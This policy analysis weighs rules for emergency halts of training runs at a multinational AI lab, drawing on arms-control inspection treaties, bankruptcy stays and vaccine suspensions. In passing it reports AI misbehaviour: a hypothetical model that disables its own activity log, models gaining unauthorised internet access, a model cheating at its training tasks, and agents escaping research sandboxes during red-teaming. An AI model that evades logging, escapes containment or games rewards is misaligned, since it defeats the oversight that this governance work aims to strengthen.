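Trade agreements often contain an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily set aside an obligation. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model governments that set trade barriers repeatedly without knowing how strongly domestic interest groups will press for protection in the future. They find that agreements with an escape clause are easier to reach and last longer. A government that uses the clause needs nobody's consent at the time, but it bears a cost that the parties negotiated in advance.

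The designers have to set the penalty for using the clause high enough that governments don't use it constantly, which would leave the agreement worth little, but low enough that a government under severe pressure doesn't abandon the agreement altogether.

Applied to a joint lab, this would mean charging a fixed price for every halt. Call the price c. A member that gains g from delaying the run would call a pretextual halt only if g is greater than c. A member that honestly sees a probability q of a disaster that would cost it L would halt if

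qL > c.

If the disaster would cost the member a thousand times the price of halting, the member would halt at any probability above 0.1%. So a price that made many halts on a pretext unprofitable would hardly discourage a member that feared a catastrophe. The price would also apply without proof of motive, so it would only have to exceed the member's gain, whereas a penalty that required proof of bad faith would have to be many times larger.

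A price of this kind is not strictly an after-the-fact sanction, because honest members pay it too. The lab could soften this by refunding the money if reviewers found that the run had been dangerous. It could also take a deposit from each member at the start, so that it wouldn't have to collect from a government that refuses to pay.

It is less clear whether the trade model's optimistic conclusion about cooperation applies to a joint lab. Governments in the model accept the penalty because they expect to go on trading with each other for years. Members of a joint lab may believe that one particular run will decide who leads in AI, and they would then have much less reason to behave well for the sake of the partnership's future. A member that stood to gain enough from delay would also accept any penalty it could bear.

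#### What happens if nobody decides

These models also differ in what happens when the reviewers fail to reach a decision.

| Model | Does the actor need permission first? | What does it owe afterwards? | If the reviewers never decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | No | An immediate report | Self-defence may continue |
| MIRI's emergency thresholds | No | The council's approval, to last beyond thirty days | The change lapses |
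| Gross's extra-legal measures | Yes, but it acts without permission | An open admission | Nobody has ratified the act, so it stays unlawful |
| Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause | No | A cost negotiated in advance | There is no motive to judge |

Members of a joint lab will often disagree about a halt, so the lab would have to choose what happens when its board deadlocks. Under a rule like Article 51, the run would stay stopped, and a single member would have a permanent veto over training. Under a thirty-day limit, the run would restart even though it might be dangerous. The limit seems better for a lab that mainly fears abuse, but only if the review is thorough enough to find most real dangers within thirty days.

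### Rivals outside the lab

The main objection to letting halts take effect first is that they give rivals outside the lab time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint lab with a lead of that size could lose it through a few long halts. The loss would be permanent if the first developer to build a much more capable system gained a lasting advantage. Even members that did not care about winning might worry, because a needless halt would make a disaster elsewhere more likely if the rival were less careful.

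This objection is strong, and the lab's ability to restart the run doesn't answer it. The better answer is to limit how much time members can take. Suppose each of nine members may call one halt a year, and every halt lapses after three days unless the board extends it. If all nine members abused the right, the lab would lose 27 days, or about 15% of a six-month lead. With a thirty-day limit like the one in MIRI's draft, nine halts in a row would take 270 days and use up the whole lead. Trade agreements limit their exceptions similarly, letting governments raise tariffs freely up to a ceiling and requiring a justification only above it.

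The true loss might be smaller, since a halt stops one run and the lab's researchers can carry on with other work. It might be larger if a member timed its halt for when a rival was about to catch up. The six-month figure is a rough estimate about American and Chinese companies, and nobody knows how large a lead a joint lab would have, if any.

To answer the objection, supporters of unscreened halts would have to show that the worst series of halts the rules allow would still leave the lab ahead of its rivals, or that falling behind for a while would do no lasting harm. They would also have to show that reviewers can examine a model properly in a few days, because a short limit on halts protects the lab's lead by letting runs restart quickly, including dangerous ones. And the lab would have to actually punish members that halted runs without good reason. Otherwise each member could trade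 its three days of delay a year for concessions.

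## The case for using both, and the inspection treaties that do

A joint lab could also combine the two approaches by giving each halt a quick check that blocks only plainly baseless requests, then reviewing the rest afterwards and punishing abuse. The check would stop some halts requested on a pretext that the threat of a penalty had failed to deter, and the penalty would deter some that the check would miss. Two arms control treaties combine screening and punishment in this way, though in very different proportions.

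### Why two weak controls can beat one

Shavell's companion paper of 1984 has the basic model. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability p(x) that it causes a harm h. Society wants to minimise the total

x + p(x)h.

A regulator does not know how much harm, h, each party could do, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability also falls short, because a party that may escape a claim, or can't pay in full, expects to bear only part of h and takes too little care. Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. Everybody has to meet the standard, and fear of liability makes the parties that could do the most harm go beyond it. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

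In an invented example, half the parties would cause a harm of 16 and the other half a harm of 144, and a party that spends x has an accident with probability 1/x.

| Policy | Spending by low-harm and high-harm parties | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 and 12 | 16.0 |
| One standard for everybody | 8.9 and 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Liability, with a 50% chance of escaping | 2.8 and 8.5 | 17.0 |
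| Both, with the standard lowered to 4 | 4 and 8.5 | 16.7 |

The result depends on liability being a strong enough deterrent. If parties had a 75% chance of escaping liability, the high-harm ones would voluntarily spend only 6, and the best policy would be the strict standard of 8.9, with liability adding nothing.

Members take care by checking the evidence before they call a halt, and an unwarranted halt does harm by wasting training time. Screening would require a minimum amount of evidence for every halt. The prospect of a penalty would make a member check further when a halt would be especially harmful, such as when a rival was close behind. In Forethought's project, the United States could veto any penalty on itself, so the lab would need to screen American halts more strictly than other members' halts.

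Shavell's model leaves out the danger of delay. Its parties lose only money by taking more care, but a member that spends another day checking its evidence may be letting a dangerous run continue. The minimum care required before a halt should therefore be lower than the model suggests.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find that parties that can't predict how strictly a court will judge them may gamble on a lenient court and take too little care. A safety standard set in advance corrects this, and they too find that it should be lower when combined with liability than when used alone. But uncertainty can also make parties take too much care, which a minimum standard doesn't correct.

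This problem would be severe in a new joint lab, because reviewers would have no earlier cases to guide them and members would have to guess what counted as abuse. Requiring a minimum of evidence before a halt would stop some members from gambling on lenient reviewers. But it wouldn't reassure an honest member that was afraid to halt, unless passing the screen also gave that member some protection in the later review.

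A screen strengthens deterrence only if the lab can also punish members for pretextual requests that the screen refuses. Suppose again that a member gains g from a pretextual halt and the lab can prove one pretext in ten, so the penalty must exceed 10g to deter the member. Now add a screen that blocks half of all pretexts. If the lab can punish only halts that took effect, the penalty must still exceed 10g, because the screen halves both the member's expected gain and its expected penalty. If the lab can also punish refused requests, and proves one in ten of those to be pretexts, a penalty of just over 5g is enough.

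### Chemical weapons: go ahead unless three-quarters object

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory. The procedure is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council and, at the same time, to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. It has to give the information that caused its concern.
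2. The director-general checks that the request is complete, helps the accuser to correct it if necessary, and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The council has 12 hours to block the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused can't take part in the decision.
4. Unless the council blocks it, the inspection goes ahead. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.
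5. The council reviews the inspectors' final report and considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

The council has 41 members, so blocking takes 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, 31 of the other 39 must agree to block. Members that abstain, or can't get instructions from their capitals in time, in effect help the accuser. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) also protect the 12 hours in small ways, by waiving the usual 72 hours' notice for a meeting and barring the council from changing the agenda once it has met.

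Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes an invented case that 28 experts worked through in 2002. The United States requests an inspection at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The chairman convenes the council at one o'clock, which leaves it under seven hours to hear the briefings and vote. Opponents of the inspection can't find enough votes to block it, and the staff have been preparing for it all along.

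Under Article IX, the council considers abuse when it reviews the final report, so there is no penalty for a request that it blocks. A state could make a baseless request, lose the vote and try again. If the council lets an inspection go ahead, it can still find later that the request was abusive.

### Nuclear tests: 30 votes to begin

Article IV of the test-ban treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), makes an inspection much harder to start. The director-general tells the accused state about the request within six hours and asks it to explain within 72 hours. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspection needs votes from at least 30 of its 51 members. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but can't vote.

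Within 25 days of the approval, the inspection team sends the council a progress report. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all the members votes within 72 hours to end it. But drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a majority in favour.

The penalties are also heavier than in the chemical weapons treaty. If the council refuses a request or ends an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The council can therefore punish a state for asking, and the calculation above suggests a joint lab should be able to do the same.

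| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not go ahead |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to block | 30 of 51 to approve |
| Time allowed | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Penalty for a refused request | None provided | Costs, or suspension of rights |
| Votes needed to find abuse | 28 (two-thirds) | 34 (two-thirds) |

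The number of votes needed to find abuse is inferred from each council's general rule for matters of substance. If that inference is right, 22 members of the test-ban council can block an inspection by withholding their votes, but punishing the accuser takes 34 votes. A council that doubts a request would probably refuse it without ruling on abuse.

#### How 30 became the number

In a draft of May 1996, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, proposed the simple majority that China rejected. China pointed out that the council could settle procedural questions by a simple majority but needed two-thirds for substantive ones, and argued that launching an inspection was clearly substantive.

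According to ACRONYM, Britain, France, Russia and China were willing in June to accept a three-fifths majority, but the United States refused to go above a simple majority. Ramaker kept the simple majority in his June text and announced that the negotiations were over. In August the Americans and the Chinese settled on 30 votes, halfway between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34), and one short of three-fifths. Ramaker had refused to reopen the text for states with other objections, so he presented the change as one of several "procedural" modifications, though it was the only substantive one.

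#### The Australian and Iranian drafts

Earlier in 1996 Australia and Iran had each put forward a complete draft treaty. To many delegations' surprise, both split an inspection into two phases, as the Americans wanted. The first phase would normally go ahead by default and would consist of visual checks, flights over the site and focused monitoring. If suspicion remained, a much more intrusive second phase could follow with the approval of two-thirds of the council.

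The drafts set stricter checks for more intrusive steps. The final treaty kept a second decision but put the strict vote at the beginning, where delay does the most damage, and the lenient one at day 25.

The two-phase design would suit a halt better than either treaty does. A member could stop a run for a short time unless nearly everyone else objected, but would need the others' approval for a longer stop. The lab would then lose little time to a halt called on a pretext, and members would see some evidence before voting on a longer one.

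### A right that nobody has used

Tucker found that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the first five years of the chemical weapons treaty. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, reported none after sixteen years, and no request since then is publicly known. The OPCW published a note on its readiness for such an inspection in July 2025. That October, its director-general reminded its council that only member states, not OPCW staff, can start an investigation.

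IDSA's explanation for this record, trust between the members, is hard to believe because by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker lists more plausible reasons for holding back, including fear of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources.

States have preferred to raise their suspicions in ways other than challenge inspections. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes several cases. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels and then, with other states, imposed economic sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats. When 45 states put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Russia called their suspicions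 far-fetched and circulated confidential letters. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

The chemical weapons treaty has not led to the flood of frivolous inspection requests that some governments feared in the test-ban talks, even though the support of 11 of its 41 council members can be enough to let an inspection go ahead. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of a light screen. But we can't tell whether reviewing requests afterwards deterred abuse, because few states may have wanted to make any request. The power to halt training would not make a joint lab safer if its members were equally reluctant to use it on a dangerous run.

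Members of a joint lab might be less reluctant to halt a run than governments are to request a challenge inspection. A government that requests one is publicly accusing another government of a crime, while a member that halts a run is mostly casting doubt on a model. Retaliation is also less natural when all the members own the same run, though a member could still block something else in response.

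The test-ban treaty has no inspection record because it is not yet in force. It takes effect only when all 44 listed states have ratified it, and Chalmers and Wingo note that Israel, India and Pakistan are among those that have not. China and the United States, whose bargain produced the 30-vote rule, have not ratified it either. Chalmers and Wingo also cite a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the council may require so much evidence to approve an inspection that none ever happens.

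In 2002 a working group began drafting guidelines and template letters for the treaty's consultation rules, but it shelved them a year later and has not gone back to them. It is still unclear what explanation the director-general could get from an accused state in the few days before the vote. A joint lab with a deadline of hours would need to write and rehearse such procedures before the first halt.

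### Where a halt differs from an inspection

The 12-hour window for a vote in the chemical weapons treaty adds almost no delay, because the inspectors need at least that long to get ready and travel. In Tucker's hypothetical case, the OPCW wants to send 30 people, and the two airlines that fly to the country can each take only ten a day. The council could have deliberated until the next morning without delaying anyone. With a training halt, nearly all of the delay comes from the screening itself. A lab that adopted the treaty's 12 hours would be using a time limit chosen for a much slower operation.

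An inspection also produces the evidence for judging the accuser. The team reports what it found, and the council can compare the report with the original request. A halt preserves only a copy of the model, and reviewers learn little from it unless the lab's rules require someone to examine it.

Both treaties keep the accuser and the accused out of the vote, which leaves the decision to dozens of states with no direct interest. In a nine-member lab, every member has a stake in the training run. The lab could exclude the member that called the halt, and perhaps the one whose company is training the model. But three-quarters of nine, rounded up, is seven, so with two members excluded, all seven others would have to agree to block the halt. The required fraction would have to change with the size of the group.

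### How bankruptcy law treats repeat filers

American bankruptcy law has a widely used halt that takes effect before anyone checks whether it is justified. When somebody files for bankruptcy, section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code immediately bars most creditors from collecting debts, seizing property or foreclosing on a house. This automatic stay gives an honest debtor time to reorganise, and a creditor who thinks it is unjustified can ask the judge to lift it.

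Some debtors abused the stay by filing just before a foreclosure sale, letting the court dismiss the case, and filing again before the next sale. Congress responded in 2005 by weakening the stay for individuals who file repeatedly. Their protection now depends on how many of their cases were pending and dismissed in the previous year.

| Dismissed cases in the past year | What happens on filing | A possible rule for halts |
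|---|---|---|
| None | The stay starts at once | The halt takes effect at once |
| One | The stay starts but lapses after 30 days unless the court extends it | The halt takes effect but lapses sooner |
| Two or more | No stay unless the court orders one | The halt needs prior approval |

To get an extension, the debtor has to show within the 30 days that the new case is in good faith. In many cases the law presumes bad faith, and the debtor needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut it. (Courts disagree about how much of the property loses its protection when the stay lapses.)

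This would be attractive for a joint lab because the first halt, which might be the one that matters, takes effect without delay. The lab also wouldn't have to prove anyone's motive. It could count the halts that the other members had declined to extend, and screen only halts by members with poor records. Limiting a member's right to halt is also a penalty that the lab can impose without collecting money.

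The comparison fails in one important way. A debtor who files again a month later usually has the same debts and the same house, so the second filing is suspicious, but a model in training may become much more capable in that time. The member that raised a false alarm in March may be the one paying most attention in April, and the rule would slow it down just when the danger was real. A joint lab should probably clear members' records whenever a run enters a new stage, or let a member regain its full right by presenting a new test result.

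Members could also take turns, since nine members would have nine first halts between them. Bankruptcy judges dealt with a similar tactic, in which debtors gave relatives shares of a house and the relatives then filed for bankruptcy one after another. If a judge finds such a scheme, an order lifting the stay can bind later filings over the same house for two years. The lab could likewise count halts per run instead of per member. But then a government that wanted the run to continue could use up the allowance by calling one or two baseless halts early, and everyone else's halts would have to be screened.

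### One disputed halt under three sets of rules

Suppose a lab with Forethought's nine founders is post-training a model to write software. The Dutch government asks for a halt because the model switched off part of its own activity log in one of the government's tests. The lab's engineers suspect a fault in the test. The Netherlands lost a vote on the site of the next data centre two weeks earlier, and several members think the request is revenge.

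Under all three sets of rules, the operators save a copy of the model and cut any outside connections at once. The rest differs:

- **Screening only.** A panel of three experts has 12 hours. The run stops if the panel has not refused the request by then.
- **Sanction only.** The run stops immediately, and the halt lasts three days unless the Dutch withdraw it or the members extend it. Reviewers then look for abuse.
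- **Both.** The run stops after one hour unless seven of the other eight members vote to block the halt as baseless. It restarts after 24 hours unless six of the nine vote to extend the halt. The same review follows.

Suppose first that the engineers are right and the test was faulty.

| Time | Screening only | Sanction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Training continues | Training stops | Training continues |
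| Hour 1 | The panel is rerunning the test | The Dutch give written reasons | Four members vote to block, too few, and training stops |
| Hour 12 | The rerun finds the fault and the panel refuses the halt | The engineers find the fault | The engineers find the fault |
| Hour 24 | Training continues | Training is still stopped | Two members vote to extend, too few, and training restarts |
| Hour 72 | Training continues | The halt lapses and training restarts | Training continues |
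| Week 6 | No review | The reviewers can't establish a motive | The reviewers can't establish a motive, but the next Dutch halt lapses sooner |
| Time lost | None | 72 hours | 23 hours |

Screening does best here. It lets the Netherlands try again on Tuesday, though, unless the lab limits repeat requests.

The sanction-only column is based on the assumption that the Dutch do not withdraw the halt. An honest government probably would withdraw it at hour 12, once the fault was clear. A government that wanted revenge would have a reason to use all 72 hours, which would give the reviewers their best evidence of a motive. The combined rules mostly remove this test because the other members end the halt at hour 24, although the Dutch vote on the extension would still be some evidence of motive.

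Suppose the model did switch off the log and behaves well during the rerun. Under screening alone, the panel wrongly refuses the halt at hour 12, and the run continues with no planned check that could catch the mistake. Under the sanction-only rules, the engineers have 72 hours to test the copy in other ways. Under the combined rules they have 23, and the Dutch have to persuade five other members by Tuesday morning. If the danger were minutes away, only the sanction-only rules would have stopped the run in time.

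The one-hour vote had no effect in either version. It would have mattered only if the Dutch had offered no test result or had complained openly about the data centre, and even then two friendly members could have saved the halt by abstaining. Most of the benefit of the combined rules comes from the vote at hour 24, which a lab with no screen could also adopt. The lab could reasonably apply the one-hour vote only to a member whose recent halts the others had refused to extend. A first halt would then take effect immediately, and the lab would lose one more hour of training.

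## What it costs to block a warranted halt or honour an unwarranted one

The combined rules wasted 23 hours of training if the Dutch test was faulty, and the screening-only rules let a dangerous run continue if it was sound. A lab choosing between such rules has to decide how much worse the second mistake is than the first, and guess how often a halt will be warranted.

### A simple model

Let p be the share of halts that are warranted, B the cost of blocking a warranted halt and H the cost of honouring an unwarranted one. (B is a net figure: the harm from the dangerous run, minus whatever the lab saves by not stopping.) A lab that honours every halt loses (1 − p)H per halt on average, and a lab that blocks every halt loses pB. Honouring them all is better when

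p > H/(B + H).

Let B be the loss from blocking a warranted halt and H the loss from honouring an unwarranted one. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so the units can be anything. With B = 1000 and H = 10, honouring every halt is better than blocking every halt if more than 10/1010, or about 1%, of halts are warranted. Given only those two options, the lab should honour every halt even if 98 in 100 are unwarranted.

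Now add a screen that stops a share c of the unwarranted halts and wrongly blocks a share m of the warranted ones. Per halt, it saves (1 − p)cH and costs pmB, so it pays only if

m < (1 − p)cH/(pB).

The table keeps B = 1000 and H = 10 and assumes that the screen stops 70% of unwarranted halts.

| Share of halts that are warranted (p) | Average loss if the lab honours every halt | Average loss if the lab blocks every halt | The screen pays if m is below |
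|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 700 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 8 | 200 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 50 | 13% |
| 2% | 9.8 | 20 | 34% |

In the first row, 30 of every 100 halts are unwarranted, and the screen stops 21 of them, which saves 210. Blocking one warranted halt loses 1000, so the screen comes out ahead only if it blocks fewer than about 0.3% of the 70 warranted halts. In the last row, 98 of every 100 halts are unwarranted, and the screen stops about 69 of them, which saves 686. Only two halts are warranted, so the screen still comes out ahead if it blocks each of them a third of the time.

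So the same screen could be very harmful in one lab and valuable in another, depending on how often members misuse the right to halt. Both pretextual halts and honest mistakes lower p. In the nine-member example, if one checkpoint in a hundred were dangerous, only about one halt in eighteen would be warranted, even with no abuse.

A new lab won't know p, but because the losses are proportional to p, it should use the average of its guesses, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If it thought 70% and 2% equally likely, the average would be 36% and the limit on m about 1.2%, much closer to the strict case than to the lax one.

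### Delay and deterrence

A screen can also let a share d of warranted halts through too late. Ignoring a small overlap, the screen does more good than harm only if m + d stays below the limit. When 70% of halts are warranted, even a screen that made no errors would do more harm than good if it made one warranted halt in 300 come too late. When 2% are warranted, a screen could block a tenth of the warranted halts, let another tenth through too late, and still do more good than harm.

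The same limit applies to penalties. If a member sees a real danger but doesn't call a halt for fear of a penalty, the lab loses B, just as if a screen had blocked the halt. In a lab where 70% of halts were warranted, a penalty that prevented 70% of the unwarranted ones would do more harm than good if it also deterred more than 0.3% of the warranted ones.

Penalties also change the mix of halts that reach the screen. Suppose that two out of 100 halts are warranted, and that a penalty deters 80 of the others without deterring any honest member. Two of the remaining 20 are then warranted, so p rises from 2% to 10% and the limit on m falls from 34% to 6.3%. A lab with effective penalties should therefore loosen its screen or drop it, which fits Shavell's finding that a regulator can set a lower standard when liability also applies.

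The model counts only the halts that members call. It leaves out the harm done when a member wins a concession by threatening a halt, so a low number of halts wouldn't prove that nobody was abusing the right.

### What the training pauses of 2026 cost

The values of 1000 and 10 are invented. The best evidence on H comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own work. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks in April, partly because faulty tasks were piling up faster than it could fix them. The later pauses followed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to the internet or outside computer systems. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which the model practises on sets of tasks, called environments, and earns rewards for good results.

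| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

The summer entry for OpenAI comes from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also reports that the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't put a price on them. Anthropic also gave no price for its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but it did disclose a smaller loss from February, when it threw away three days of training because the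 model had learned to cheat at its tasks.

The cost of idle chips can be estimated roughly. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming an hour on one chip is worth $3, 100,000 idle chips cost $7.2 million a day, or about $100 million over two weeks. Forethought wants its joint project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At ten times the size, a two-week halt would cost about $1 billion.

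This is probably too high for most halts, because operators can give the chips other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during its summer pause. Its new safeguards may also use up more computing power than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which over a year equals 73 days of that activity.

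Some of the time spent paused was useful. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic checked its environments during its April freeze and found problems in more than 10% of them. Engineers might find similar faults during a mistaken halt if they had something to look for.

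But the companies chose when to pause and what to keep running. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that neither company stopped everything, and that Anthropic's RL pause was plausibly much more expensive than its pause in cyber evaluations. A joint-lab member with a grudge would pick the run that mattered most and the worst moment to stop it. So a pretextual halt would probably cost more than the 2026 pauses did.

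The companies' releases don't show how much a pause sets a lab back. OpenAI released Astra sixteen days after describing its summer pause, and Anthropic released a model at about the same time, but the commentary's author suspects that Anthropic had finished training it long before. The effect of a pause would show up in later models.

OpenAI has shown how it weighs needless pauses against missed ones in one setting. When its monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule is sensible if a needless pause does little harm, which is usually true when only one activity stops and the rest of the lab carries on.

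#### Losing ground to rivals

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If each day of pause shortened that lead by a day, OpenAI's two pauses together would have used up about 12% of it.

Only rivals that already have the chips could take advantage so quickly. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A state starting from nothing could therefore gain very little from a halt of a few days, but a lot from a halt of half a year. This is a good reason to think that H rises more than proportionally with the length of the halt.

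### What delaying advanced AI costs everybody else

A slower lab also delays whatever good its models would do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that this delay does enormous harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that AI much smarter than humans could cure disease and reverse ageing.

His simplest model gives people alive today another 40 years on average without such an AI. With it they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If launching the AI carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

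(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the model is based only on expected years of life. By the same calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Few people would accept that trade. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. He acknowledges that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

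The case for halting is stronger in Bostrom's more detailed models, which assume that the risk falls as safety researchers make progress, and that progress is fastest just after developers have the dangerous system to study. He expects a burst lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still rapid progress. In many of his scenarios the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or a few years. So even if delay is very harmful, a halt of several days late in training could be worthwhile if researchers used the time. Early in pre-training they would have much less to study.

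Other people think delay is good in itself. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A government that agreed with the group would assign a negative H to most halts. It could stop a run that posed no special danger and sincerely believe that this helped everyone, although the other members would probably call its reasoning a pretext.

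### How bad it would be to block a warranted halt

Nobody has measured B, and published estimates of catastrophic risk are about AI in general and vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom cites as the extreme case, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Bostrom's tables run from 1% to 99% risk to cover the whole range of possibilities.

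In the model, q is the chance that a particular run ends in catastrophe if the lab blocks a warranted halt. It could be much smaller than the overall risk from AI, since other safeguards might work or another member might stop the run a day later.

Bostrom's death toll provides a way to put B and H in the same units. If a three-day halt delayed superintelligence by three days, and superintelligence would have prevented every death, the halt would cost 510,000 lives. A catastrophe would kill about 8 billion people, so B is 8 billion times q. (The cost of the halt is subtracted from B in principle, but it hardly changes the result.)

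| Chance of catastrophe if the lab blocks a warranted halt (q) | B divided by H | Lab should honour every halt rather than block every halt if p is above | Limit on m when 70% of halts are warranted | Limit on m when 2% are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 6% | 1.9% | None: blocking every halt is cheaper |
| 1% | 160 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 2.2% |

The ratio of 100 in the first example corresponds to a q of about 0.6%. These figures favour the opponents of halts, because stopping one run for three days would probably delay superintelligence by less than three days, and people wouldn't stop dying the moment it arrived. Counting future generations would make B larger still.

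But many of the dangers members notice may be far short of extinction. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A halt that prevented a break-in of that kind would be warranted, but the break-in might well do less damage than two weeks of idle chips. If most warranted halts are like this, B is modest on average and nearly all of it comes from a few rare halts. A screen should then be judged mainly on whether it lets those halts through.

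### The AstraZeneca suspensions of 2021

There is better data on precautionary halts in other fields. In March 2021 European governments received reports of blood clots in people who had taken AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, a study of the early vaccination campaign. The European Medicines Agency had opened a formal investigation on 11 March, and on 18 March it declared that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most of the countries resumed using the vaccine after about a week.

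In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated how many deaths a permanent stop to vaccination would have caused. They simulated the epidemic for 500 days, with and without 100,000 doses a day. Stopping led to about 9,000 extra deaths in Italy, where the virus was spreading faster, and 1,200 in France. They also estimated that blood clots from the vaccine would occur in six cases per million doses, or 300 cases in 50 million doses. The clots could therefore kill at most 300 people in each country, or about 15 at a more realistic death rate of 5%.

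By rough estimates, a long and complete halt to vaccination would have killed at least four times as many people as it saved in France, and thirty times as many in Italy. The actual suspensions were much shorter. Faranda and colleagues also simulated temporary stops and found that deaths rose with their length. Giving doses at twice the speed afterwards only halved the loss, because people who had gone without the vaccine had already infected others. A joint lab that plans to make up for a halt by working faster later may likewise recover only part of the time.

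Many experts feared that the suspensions would also damage trust in vaccines. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, tested this by comparing 19 countries that paused with nine that didn't. After the pause, uptake of first doses of any Covid vaccine was 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, and uptake of both doses was 1.49% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed, and people in the nine other countries had heard about the suspensions too. Still, it is fairly good evidence that a short, clearly explained halt needn't do lasting harm to confidence. Bostrom worries that an AI pause that seems pointless will make people less willing to pause when it matters.

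The suspensions also turned out to be partly right. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, write that on 16 March German authorities reported seven cases of a severe clot in the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than normal. On 7 April the EMA concluded that unusual clots were a very rare side effect, but still thought the vaccine worth using.

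Whether the vaccine was worth the risk depended on age. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* modelled France from May to September 2021 and found that using the vaccine in people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths and cause three. Among people under 30 it would prevent only four deaths, and in the younger groups the risks could outweigh the benefits. Several countries eventually restricted the vaccine to older people. A joint lab may likewise find that a run is dangerous only in one respect, such as the model's access to certain tools, and that stopping that part gives up much less than stopping the whole run.

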